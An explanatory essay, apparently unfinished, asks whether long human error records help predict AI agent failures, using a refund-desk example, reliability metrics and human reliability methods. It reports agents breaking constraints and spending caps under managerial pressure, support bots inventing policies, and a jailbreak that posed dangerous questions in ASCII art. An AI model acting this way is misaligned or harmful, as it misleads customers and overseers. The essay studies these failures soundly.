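# Does a long human track record on a task make AI failures on it more predictable?

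## What a human track record contains and what counts as predicting a failure

A human track record is the documented history of how often people fail at a task, in what ways, under what conditions and with what consequences. Driving, reading mammograms, writing software and handling customer requests all have one, because people have done this work for decades and had reason to record the mistakes. AI systems now do some of the same work, and regulators, insurers and managers want to know whether the human record helps them predict how those systems will fail. The answer depends a lot on what they count as predicting a failure.

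Suppose a retailer whose clerks have settled refund requests for twenty years hands the work to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. The agent looks up the order, checks the policy, writes to the customer and sends the money. Refunds are a familiar task, meaning one with a long human track record. Settling disputes with customers' own AI shopping agents would be a novel task, meaning one that people have rarely done or on which they have never counted their errors. To calculate an error rate, the company also needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of work over which it counts failures. Forty wrong refunds could be a very bad result in 800 requests (5%) but a very good one in 80,000 (0.05%).

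An overseer is a person or AI system that checks the agent's refunds and can correct or stop them. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which a system was trained or tested and those it handles in use. It occurs, for example, if the company tests the agent on requests from the spring and then receives many gift returns without receipts in December. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds a given share of the time, often half. Researchers measure that length by how long a skilled person takes, such as four minutes for an ordinary refund and perhaps two hours for a contested one. Correlated failures occur together because one cause affects many copies or systems. A clerk who misreads a new policy affects only their own work, but a thousand copies of the agent can all misapply it on the same morning.

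After a month, the company has the agent's own record as well as the clerks' twenty years. It can combine them using a credibility weight, which is the share of an estimate that rests on the system's own experience. The rest comes from a wider reference group, here the clerks. If the clerks failed on 5% of refunds, the agent has so far failed on 2%, and the weight is 0.4, the agent's estimated failure rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.8%.

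### What a good record holds

The US food-benefit program SNAP keeps a public record of work similar to a refund desk's. Its clerks apply rules to a household's documents to calculate a payment. According to *SNAP Quality Control*, a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) page, state agencies review about 50,000 cases a year and federal reviewers check about half of those again. The reviewers interview households and verify their circumstances, so they can find errors that nobody complained about. USDA (2026) put the payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in over- and underpayments.

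A failure rate like that requires more than the number of failures and the amount of work in which they occurred. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, explains that classical reliability engineering also requires a definition of failure, a known mix of demands on the system and a bounded set of operating conditions. They think all three are still ill-defined for AI agents in general, but a company running a refund desk can at least write them down for that task.

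Record keepers also sort errors by type. USDA separates overpayments from underpayments, and mistakes by the agency from mistakes by the household. Aviation investigators also classify the causes behind an error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the four levels of their scheme as unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. A method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts human failures by the function that broke down: detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution or coordination between teams. At the refund desk, a clearer policy manual would not help a clerk who overlooks a "final sale" mark, which is a failure of detection, or one who types $910 for $190, which is a failure of execution.

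The conditions that raise error rates are probably the most studied part of the human record. HEART, a method that hazardous industries have used since the 1980s, starts with a basic error probability for one of nine types of task, then multiplies it for each condition that applies from a list of 38. To check the multipliers, Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, reviewed about 25,000 papers and abstracts and found 180 with usable error data. At most, unfamiliarity with a task makes an error about 17 times as likely, time pressure about 11 times, distraction 4 times and boredom 1.4 times.

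*Estimating the impact of label design* applies the method to nurses giving intravenous medicines. The basic probability of an error is 0.002. Lack of time multiplies it by 10, weak independent checking by 2.7 and interruptions by 3.7, which brings it to 0.2. A confusing label multiplies it by another 6.6, giving 1.33, which the researchers cap at 1 because a probability can't be higher. Bell and Williams concede that the size of each effect is doubtful, but they are more confident about which conditions matter more than others. An overseer can use such a ranking to decide when to check more closely, even if the probabilities are rough.

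Finally, a human track record includes the procedures people developed to catch errors. States with a SNAP error rate of 6% or more must write a corrective plan, and a refund desk might require a supervisor's approval above $500. Such rules are evidence about past failures, but they also keep the reported error rate down. If an AI agent can send a $900 refund without approval, the clerks' old error rate was measured with a safeguard that the agent doesn't have.

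### What records leave out

Even a careful record can omit or obscure failures. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), from an association of human-services agencies, notes that the rate ignores discrepancies of up to $58 and does not cover denied applications. A refund record that left out denied requests would miss every customer whom a clerk wrongly turned away. The SNAP rate also weights errors by dollars, so it does not show how often clerks fail. A rate of 10% could mean that one household in ten received a payment it had no right to, or that four in ten received 25% too much.

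Unreported errors leave a bigger gap in the record. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) traced known cases of harm to Medicare patients back to the hospitals where they happened. Its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that the hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had missed half, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 49% of the 266 events were absent from the systems, and that it was unclear whether another 16% had been captured.

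Undercounting on that scale can reverse a comparison. Suppose the refund clerks logged errors on 5% of requests but missed as many as they logged, so the true rate was 10%. If the company audits all the agent's refunds and finds 8% wrong, the agent will look worse than the clerks even though its true error rate is lower.

Track records also omit most near misses. If a clerk types $1,900, notices, and changes it to $190, a record of money paid won't show the mistake. Aviation and other safety-critical fields do collect near misses, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's data tables include figures on error recovery, but most offices have nothing comparable. A company handing over a task therefore knows how many errors got past its clerks but not how many the clerks caught themselves. AI incident databases don't yet fill this gap. Ezell and colleagues note that they depend on voluntary reports,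 which usually omit what an investigator would want, such as the agent's written reasoning.

### Four forecasts

Predicting a failure can mean predicting how often the system fails (the rate), on which requests (the case), in what way (the kind) or how badly (the severity). A system can be predictable in one of these respects but not in another.

Suppose two agents each fail on 5 refunds in 100. Agent A fails on every foreign-currency refund, and 5 requests in 100 are of that kind. Agent B fails at random. Their failure rates are equally predictable, but a supervisor can prevent all 5 of agent A's failures by taking over the 5 foreign-currency requests. Taking over any 5 of agent B's requests prevents a quarter of one failure on average, and the supervisor would have to check all 100 to be sure of catching every failure.

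*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the same point with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average success rate of 62.5%. For one of them, a single feature, how winding the road is, predicts success quite well. For two others, any pattern is complicated, if there is one at all. Randomness within a single case also limits prediction. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves a refund on 3 of 5 identical attempts, so studying the request can't reveal whether the agent will approve it on a given attempt.

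Knowing what kind of failure to expect can make up for not knowing which requests will fail. If agent B fails at random but always by paying the customer twice, a simple check for duplicate payments will stop these failures.

Severity is hard to measure because the errors that matter most may be too rare to show up in a test. Suppose two companies each process 10,000 refunds and make 500 errors. At the first, every error costs $4. At the second, 499 errors cost $2 each and one costs $1,002. Both companies have the same error rate, total loss ($2,000) and average loss per error. But an auditor who randomly samples 1,000 refunds at the second company has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing the $1,002 error, which accounts for half the loss.

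### Scoring a forecast of failure

Many agents can attach a confidence figure to each piece of work, and so can an outside monitor. Rabanser and colleagues compare agents by scoring these figures in three ways.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. With perfect calibration, work given 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose the agent handles 60 refunds with 90% confidence and gets 54 right, or 90%. It handles another 40 with 80% confidence and gets only 24 right, or 60%. The gap between confidence and success rate is zero for the first group and 0.20 for the second. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the refunds gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

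Good calibration can be nearly useless to an overseer. An agent that fails 5% of the time and reports 95% confidence on every refund is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the overseer choose which refunds to check. The scores lack discrimination, which is the ability to rank successes above failures, whatever the scores' absolute level. To measure discrimination, researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the success has the higher score. Suppose three correct refunds have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The success has the higher score in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so discrimination is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance would give 0.5. Halving all five scores would make the calibration much worse but wouldn't change the discrimination, because the scores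 would stay in the same order.

The Brier score covers both properties at once. It goes back to Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which dealt with weather forecasts, and is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. For the same five refunds it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.09) / 5 = 0.158. Stating the average success rate of 60% every time would have scored 0.24, so these confidence figures do carry information. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so in their results higher is better.)

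Current models can rank better than chance without being well calibrated. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models including GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5 did so, but their Brier scores were worse than those of a constant 50% forecast, mainly because of poor calibration. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses a small second model to forecast a coding agent's failures. Training that model to imitate the agent raised its improvement over a constant base-rate forecast from about 2% to about 21%, but the researchers still call its output a failure-likelihood score rather than a calibrated probability.

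### Measuring shared errors

If the clerks' record is to help with predicting the case, the agent should tend to fail where clerks failed. Error consistency measures how far two decision-makers err on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed the measure in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Its formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

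where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. The correction is necessary because accurate decision-makers agree most of the time anyway. Two that are each right on 95% of cases, and err independently, already agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them, as Athreya and Malladi note in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026).

If a clerk and the agent handle the same 1,000 refunds and make 50 errors each, 30 of them on the same refunds, they are both right on 930 and observed agreement is 0.96. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58. Independent errors would have overlapped on only two or three refunds. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer an interpretation for deciders of equal accuracy: a kappa of 0.58 would result if the agent copied the clerk's success or failure on 58% of cases and was independent on the rest.

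Kappa can understate how well the clerk's errors predict the agent's when their accuracies differ. Suppose the agent makes only 10 errors to the clerk's 50, and all 10 fall on refunds that the clerk also got wrong. This is very useful to an overseer, who could find every agent failure by checking those 50 refunds. Yet kappa is only 0.32, the highest value possible with these error counts. If either one makes no errors, kappa is zero, and if neither does, it is undefined. Estimates of kappa are also noisy. Klein and colleagues find that with 400 cases a 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2, and more when errors are few.

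A kappa of 1 is not a sensible target either. Athreya and Malladi report that pairs of people who identified objects from silhouettes averaged only 0.49, and individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Kappa also does not distinguish between kinds of error. If a clerk pays twice and an agent refuses to pay, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

### Why familiar and novel tasks are hard to compare

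If a study finds that an agent's failures are easier to forecast on refunds than on some novel task, the long human record might be the reason. But familiar tasks also tend to have far more relevant training text and clearer rules, which could explain the difference. Rabanser and colleagues raise this possibility about their own two benchmarks, because the simulated customer-service desk is more structured than the open-ended research tasks.

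Grading is also easier on tasks with a long human track record, though less reliably than one might hope. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original customer-service benchmark, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, calibration improved noticeably, because an agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident when that solution is marked wrong. If ordinary tasks like changing a flight can have such faulty answer keys, tasks with no settled right answers will likely have worse ones, and some of their apparent unpredictability will come from grading errors.

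Differences in failure rate can distort comparisons of predictability. If an agent fails on 5% of refunds, a forecaster who gives every refund a 95% chance of success gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without knowing anything about individual cases. If the agent fails on half of its novel tasks, a constant 50% forecast gets a worse score of 0.25. Comparing the raw scores can therefore make the familiar task seem more predictable when the agent is just better at it. Comparing each score with the score of a constant forecast at that task's base rate removes most of this problem. Task length can also distort the comparison, because a four-minute refund offers fewer chances to go wrong than a two-day project.

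A fair test would pair tasks of similar length, difficulty, clarity and grading quality that differ only in whether people have counted human errors on them. Such pairs are scarce, partly because many tasks got their clear rules and answer keys through years of counting errors. A study that holds these factors equal may therefore remove some of the record's effect, while one that lets them vary will attribute effects of the training data to the record.

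## The case that the human record carries over to AI

People who think the human record carries over expect an AI agent to fail on many of the same requests as a clerk, in similar ways and under similar conditions. The clerks' twenty years of errors would then be a good first guide to the agent's. They don't claim that the agent thinks like a clerk or will fail as often. Safety engineers who study mistakes in power stations work from a similar idea, and some now want to extend it to AI. Regulators who judge automated cars against a careful human driver use a version of it, as do evaluators who rate a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

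### Why errors might carry over

Some refund requests are hard for both clerks and AI agents, such as when two products have nearly identical codes or the policy never defines "opened". The psychologist James Reason called such sources of error latent conditions. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that Reason thought them important because investigators can find them in advance but can't predict the individual slip that sets off an accident. A company that has found latent conditions by counting clerks' errors can expect some of them to cause errors by the agent too.

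The human record may also carry over because language models learn from text and code that people wrote, mistakes included, and a company may train its agent further on the clerks' past decisions. If the policy allows customers to return opened headphones but 70% of clerks wrongly refuse these returns, a model that learns to give the most likely decision will refuse them nearly every time. It will rarely copy a typing slip that clerks make once in 500 refunds, because the correct entry is always far more likely. Training on human work should therefore pass on shared misunderstandings more reliably than lapses of attention.

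Models may also pick up stranger habits from human text. *StressPrompt* (2024) tested models with prompts that described different levels of stress. They did best on reasoning and instruction-following tasks at moderate levels, as people do according to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology. Models have no physical stress response, so the most likely source of the pattern is the text they learned from. Newer models may differ.

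The remaining reasons concern oversight. Staff usually discover a wrong refund within weeks, when a customer complains or the accounts don't balance, and they can work out what the payment should have been. Developers can then correct the agent before it repeats the error thousands of times. The company also has existing checks, such as a search for duplicate payments, which works the same way whether a clerk or an agent sent the money. Quick feedback and good checks would help even if the agent's errors were nothing like the clerks', as long as they showed up in the payments. Only the difficulty of the task and the agent's training on human work give a reason to expect similar errors.

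Some safety consultants already apply this reasoning. Paradies (2025), who writes for the accident-investigation company TapRooT, suggests that investigators treat AI errors the same as human ones. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* argues more cautiously that traditional factors such as time pressure, procedures and interface design still apply to work shared between people and AI, but adds failures specific to AI, such as invented facts. Both firms sell the methods they recommend, and neither reports a test of them on AI agents.

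### The careful driver as a legal standard

Lawmakers have written a human benchmark into the rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on the motorway while a person stays ready to take over. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. Some of its requirements are numerical. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead. For conditions that the numbers don't cover, the regulation requires the system to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

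To apply such a standard, regulators have to decide which crashes a careful driver would have avoided. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, discusses two computer models that the regulation provides for this purpose. They cover three motorway situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. In one model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. If the model driver would still have avoided the crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated car should have avoided it too.

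The models are useful only to the extent that they match how people drive. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) tested both on 38 near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving. Both behaved rather differently from the real drivers, and one generally braked later than the drivers did. The real drivers avoided a crash in all 38 cases, so a regulator who relied on that model might excuse a crash that an ordinary person would have prevented.

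The legal standard also gives the argument only limited support. It sets how well an automated car should drive, but a car could meet it and still make different mistakes from a human driver's. The regulation takes its three test situations from the dangers that human drivers face, so the tests could miss a car that brakes for no reason on an empty road.

### How human reliability analysis works

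Safety engineers have a more detailed way to turn a human record into a forecast. Human reliability analysis is a family of methods that includes HEART, with its basic error probabilities and its multipliers for bad conditions. SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US nuclear regulator, also adjusts basic probabilities with multipliers, but it separates thinking from doing. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) calls the thinking "diagnosis", which covers everything from interpreting a situation to deciding to act. The nominal error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for a simple action, such as pressing a button. The analyst then rates eight factors and applies the multipliers for those that make a real difference to each probability.

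Suppose a clerk has to settle a contested gift return. (SPAR-H's numbers are meant for nuclear plants, so this only illustrates the method.) The policy is badly written, which multiplies the probability of a wrong decision by 5. The case is moderately complex, which doubles it, and loud building work next door causes high stress, which doubles it again. The combined multiplier is 5 × 2 × 2 = 20. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H uses a formula that keeps the result below 1, where N is the nominal probability and F the combined multiplier:

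probability = (N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

This gives the decision an error probability of 0.2 / 1.19 = 0.168. The noise also doubles the probability of an error in entering the payment, from 0.001 to 0.002. The total is about 0.17, or one error in six such returns. If the company rewrites the policy, only two unfavourable factors remain and simple multiplication is enough. The decision's error probability then falls to 0.04 and the total to 0.042, a reduction of three-quarters.

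If an agent took over the same returns, building noise wouldn't disturb it, so an analyst who kept the other human values would predict an error rate of 10.1% with the bad policy and 2.1% with the rewritten one. The nominal values might be quite wrong for an agent, but if the human record carries over, the rewrite should still remove most of the agent's errors.

Two of SPAR-H's precautions would also be useful for AI. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count one cause twice. For instance, a complex task takes longer, so an analyst may penalise both the complexity and the shortage of time when only one is the real problem. SPAR-H also adjusts for errors that depend on each other. If a supervisor would wrongly approve a return 10% of the time when judging it alone, but depends heavily on the clerk's reasoning, the probability of repeating the clerk's error becomes (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55.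 With complete dependence it becomes 1. An analyst might well choose complete dependence when one copy of an AI model checks another copy of the same model.

The multipliers have a less solid basis than their precision suggests. Boring and Blackman (2007) wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* to document where the multipliers came from, because the method's main manual doesn't explain this clearly.

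### Which factors have a counterpart in an AI agent

The table lists SPAR-H's eight factors with the largest multiplier that each can apply to a diagnosis. (If time is inadequate or the person is unfit for work, SPAR-H treats failure as certain.)

| Factor | Largest multiplier | Counterpart in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 50 | Close: missing or ambiguous instructions |
| Ergonomics | 50 | Close: confusing or unreliable tools |
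| Available time | 10 | Partial: deadlines and limits on steps |
| Experience and training | 10 | Partial: relevant training data, the same for every copy |
| Stress | 5 | Partial: pressure from targets and wording |
| Complexity | 5 | Close: long tasks with many requirements |
| Fitness for duty | 5 | None for fatigue, illness or alcohol |
| Work processes | 2 | Close: approvals and handovers |

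The evidence is strongest for procedures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) rewrote task instructions to state the conditions for success explicitly, and agents then succeeded more consistently over repeated attempts. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an incomplete or ambiguous goal raises success by about 15 percentage points but does little to stop agents from breaking constraints. In *AmbiBench* (2026), the phone agent AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. This effect is large, but it can't confirm a fivefold increase in the failure rate, because AutoGLM already failed 34.8% of the detailed tasks, and failing every task would be only 2.9 times that rate.

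An agent may also fail to ask about a vague instruction when a clerk probably would. AutoGLM never asked and went ahead without the information. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that coding models struggled to tell complete requests from incomplete ones, though interacting with the user improved results by up to 74%. A multiplier taken from clerks could therefore be too low for an agent that never asks.

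Poor tools and long tasks have similar effects on agents and people. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), unreliable tool responses and longer tasks both made agents break more constraints. Compliance fell more for requirements the user had stated explicitly than for common-sense ones. The decline over a long task looks a bit like human fatigue, but a fresh session would remove the accumulated text, and the time of day shouldn't matter.

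The human record on time pressure carries over less well to AI. People make slips when they hurry, but an AI agent may not hurry when it needs to. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated against a clock and adapted poorly when the instructions gave the time limit only once. Reminding them each turn to act urgently led to more agreements and worked better than a numerical countdown. SPAR-H can at least describe this difference, because it rates the time available separately from the stress of feeling rushed.

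AI agents respond to something like stress when managers set demanding targets. In *EAIR* (2026), groups of agents paid compensation under a shared spending cap. Under mild pressure, their separate payments together exceeded the cap in 21 of 30 episodes (70%). Under strong pressure, with repeated warnings from a manager, this happened in 26 of 30 (87%). SPAR-H's formula for human error, which uses a multiplier of 2 for high stress, would raise 70% to 82%, close to the observed 87%. But with so few episodes, even the rise from 70% to 87% could be chance.

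A fixed multiplier fits other results badly. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tightened agents' targets in steps and found that violations began abruptly, once no lawful decision could meet the target. In one scenario, the cost target fell to 2,200 yuan when the legal minimum wage was 2,320. The comparison agents, whose targets stayed achievable, never broke the rule, so no multiplier could turn their violation rate into that of the other agents. Whaley and colleagues describe a "stress performance cliff" in people, beyond which most perform drastically worse. But an order that nobody can lawfully carry out seems closer to a faulty procedure than to stress.

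### The missing test

No published study appears to rate an agent's working conditions with SPAR-H or a similar method, predict its error rate and compare the prediction with the observed rate. The closest work has other aims. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to help experts estimate human error probabilities. *Report 5*, a 2026 analysis of nuclear operations, concludes that SPAR-H and two other methods need extending to cover operators who receive advice from AI. Its numbers are only illustrative because no data from evaluations of AI in nuclear plants existed as of April 2026.

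Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, had language-model agents play the control-room crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated delay before a key decision was 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 in reality. The study's design partly produced this match, because the researchers told the agents to act out particular roles and tendencies under stress, and a hidden moderator corrected any agent that recovered in a historically implausible way. The match is therefore not strong evidence that agents fail as people do.

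A proper test should be much easier to run on agents than on people. Bell and Williams found that usable data on human error are scarce, but a company could give its agent the same thousand refund requests under a clear policy and an unclear one, and measure in an afternoon how many times more errors it makes under the unclear one.

### What the view predicts

If the human record carries over, the agent's errors should cluster on the requests that clerks got wrong, and error consistency between agent and clerk should be close to that between two clerks. The conditions that most increase human error should also most increase the agent's, except those that depend on having a body, such as fatigue. The existing categories should cover nearly all the agent's errors, and its worst losses should be about as large as the clerks' worst over the same number of refunds. On familiar tasks, forecasts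 should beat a constant base rate by more than they do on novel tasks, and overseers should catch a larger share of failures.

The view doesn't require the agent and the clerks to have the same overall error rate. An agent that made a tenth as many errors as the clerks would still fit the view if it made those errors on the requests that clerks found hard. It would count against the view if the agent often failed on requests that no clerk had ever got wrong, for example by refunding a customer who had only asked about opening hours.

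## The case that AI systems fail in their own way

Other people expect a record of clerks' errors to be a poor guide to an AI agent's errors, because the agent will fail on different requests and for different reasons. Schneier and Sanders (2025) make this argument about language models in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Researchers studying automation in cockpits and control rooms had raised a related worry decades earlier.

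### Errors without warning signs

People can often guess where other people will go wrong. Schneier and Sanders point out that human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Many safeguards depend on these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes after too long at one task, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation.

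They argue that language models' mistakes do not cluster in particular areas. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident whether it is right or absurdly wrong.

If AI systems fail in their own way, safeguards designed for human clerks will miss most of an AI agent's errors. Suppose the clerks make 50 errors in 1,000 refund requests, and 40 of them fall on the 100 contested returns. A supervisor who rechecks those 100 can catch 80% of the errors. If the agent also makes 50 errors but they are spread evenly across all the requests, the same check will catch only 5 of them, or 10%.

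Schneier and Sanders suggest guarding against random errors by asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers. People would not put up with such repeated questioning. If the agent wrongly approves a return on 5% of attempts, independently each time, the majority answer from three attempts will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if it misreads the policy in the same way every time, three attempts are no better than one.

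*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures error-incoherence, the fraction of a model's error on a task that comes from random variation between attempts rather than from a consistent bias. If the correct refund is $100, and the agent pays $90 on half its attempts and $130 on the other half, the average payment is $110. Bias then contributes 10² = 100 to the average squared error and variation contributes 20² = 400, so the incoherence is 400 / 500 = 0.8. Across all the tasks and frontier models measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting.

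This supports only part of the earlier claim. An agent's errors could vary from one attempt to the next and still all occur on contested returns, in which case the supervisor could use the clerks' record to see where to look.

Schneier and Sanders also concede that some AI errors look quite human. Small changes in wording can produce very different answers from a model, and pollsters see the same thing in people. Some models favour familiar place names, and some retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle. Many tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, would work on a clerk too, but others wouldn't. One group of researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by posing them in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). A retailer's fraud records will include many cases of impersonation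 but probably none involving ASCII art.

### Why an agent doesn't just replace a clerk

Suppose a manager sorts the clerks' 50 errors into 20 typing slips and 30 misjudgements. The agent doesn't mistype, so the manager expects 30 errors after the handover. The manager is assuming that a machine can take a person's place while the rest of the system stays the same, which Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls the "Substitution Myth". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, say that substitution generally works only when the parts of a system don't interact. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that automation changes how people work, so dividing tasks between people and machines can't capture its effects.

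One such change is in the work left for people. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers leave people the tasks they can't think how to automate. Suppose the clerks fail on 2% of 800 easy requests and 17% of 200 hard ones, which is 5% overall. If the agent takes the easy requests, the clerks' error rate rises to 17% although they are no worse at the job. They may well become worse, because skills decline without practice. Bainbridge also warned that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble, and a record of operators' mistakes may omit them.

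Hospitals saw new kinds of error when doctors began to prescribe by computer. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* describes the overall fall in errors as uncontroversial, partly because nobody has to decipher handwriting any more, but it also reports new types of error and some case studies that found more severe errors than before. *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department* gives examples, including ignored notices to renew antibiotics and inflexible forms that generate incorrect orders. A hospital could have used its old records to predict the end of illegible prescriptions, but not the ignored notices.

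Pilots had similar trouble with cockpit automation. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes mode errors, in which a pilot gives a command that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. It also describes automation that silently compensates for icing or engine trouble until it nears its limits, then leaves the crew to take over late and unprepared. A human colleague would have mentioned that the aircraft was getting harder to control. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, as Hollnagel and Dekker recount, software the pilots didn't know about forced the aircraft into a dive.

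Woods (2025) extends the argument to AI agents in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. He cites a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that connections between automated systems can spread failures and create new ones. Eighteen cases can't establish how common this is. But the mechanism would apply to a refund agent that relies on a second agent to check stock, even if each agent made only the mistakes a clerk would make.

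### What nobody counted

A human track record also has a selection problem, because it contains only the mistakes that people make often enough for somebody to count. If clerks almost never get something wrong, the error form has no category for it, and the company has probably never built a check for it.

The usual example is an airline chatbot that invented a refund rule. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not allow this, and the web page linked in the same reply gave the correct rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a partial refund. Air Canada argued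 that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada chatbot case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so a person may have written the false rule into a script. Human clerks also misstate policies, and a good record of their work would include such errors.

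*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a clearer case at the company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool. Users complained that switching between devices logged them out. "Sam", an AI support bot, replied that this was expected under a new login policy. There was no new policy, and the company later said it was investigating a bug. A human clerk who didn't know the reason would more likely have said so or asked a colleague.

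Tests written for people may miss the mistakes a model makes. A store clerk who can explain the return rule for opened headphones can nearly always apply it, so a training quiz may ask only for the explanation. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such tests are valid for a model only if it misunderstands things in the ways people do. The paper examined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and found that even models with high benchmark scores often answered the key questions correctly without understanding the concept.

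The selection argument gives a reason not to assume that an agent never makes an error just because the human record has no count of it. It can't show how often the agent will make such errors. If auditors checked 100,000 of the clerks' replies for invented rules and found none, they could be fairly confident that clerks invent rules less than 3 times in 100,000, but they would have learned nothing about how often the agent does.

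### Where AI-specific errors might come from

One proposed cause is the learned shortcut, a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in training but isn't why the answer was right. Suppose most of the fraudulent claims in the agent's training data included screenshots, while honest customers sent original photos. The agent may learn to refuse screenshots. It would then do well on test cases from the same period but reject honest customers once a new app starts saving every photo as a screenshot. Clerks have prejudices too, but a model can pick up on details that no clerk would notice.

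Weak perception is a better documented cause. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. People were most accurate on the visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%). Across 19 narrower categories, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. But the researchers built the test from questions that some model had already failed, which exaggerates the contrast. For example, a refund clerk might see at once that a photo shows a scratched case and not a cracked screen, while an AI agent that makes no arithmetic mistakes might misidentify the damage.

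Another cause is the way models take in text. Software first splits the text into tokens, often chunks of several characters, and gives each token a number. A clerk comparing the order codes RX48817 and RX48871 sees the swapped digits, but a model receives a few numbers for each code and must have learned which characters they stand for. This can make counting letters or comparing codes harder for a model than summarising a contract, though an agent can avoid the problem by running a short program to compare the codes.

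Sensitivity to wording seems to be the failure least specific to AI. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar inconsistencies in people and language models when a single word in a question changed.

These causes suggest that AI errors are not random. If the company knows that its agent is poor at judging photos, it can send every claim with a photo to a clerk. The agent's failures would be fairly predictable, but the company would be predicting them from what it knows about the agent, not from the clerks' record.

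### The reply from newer models

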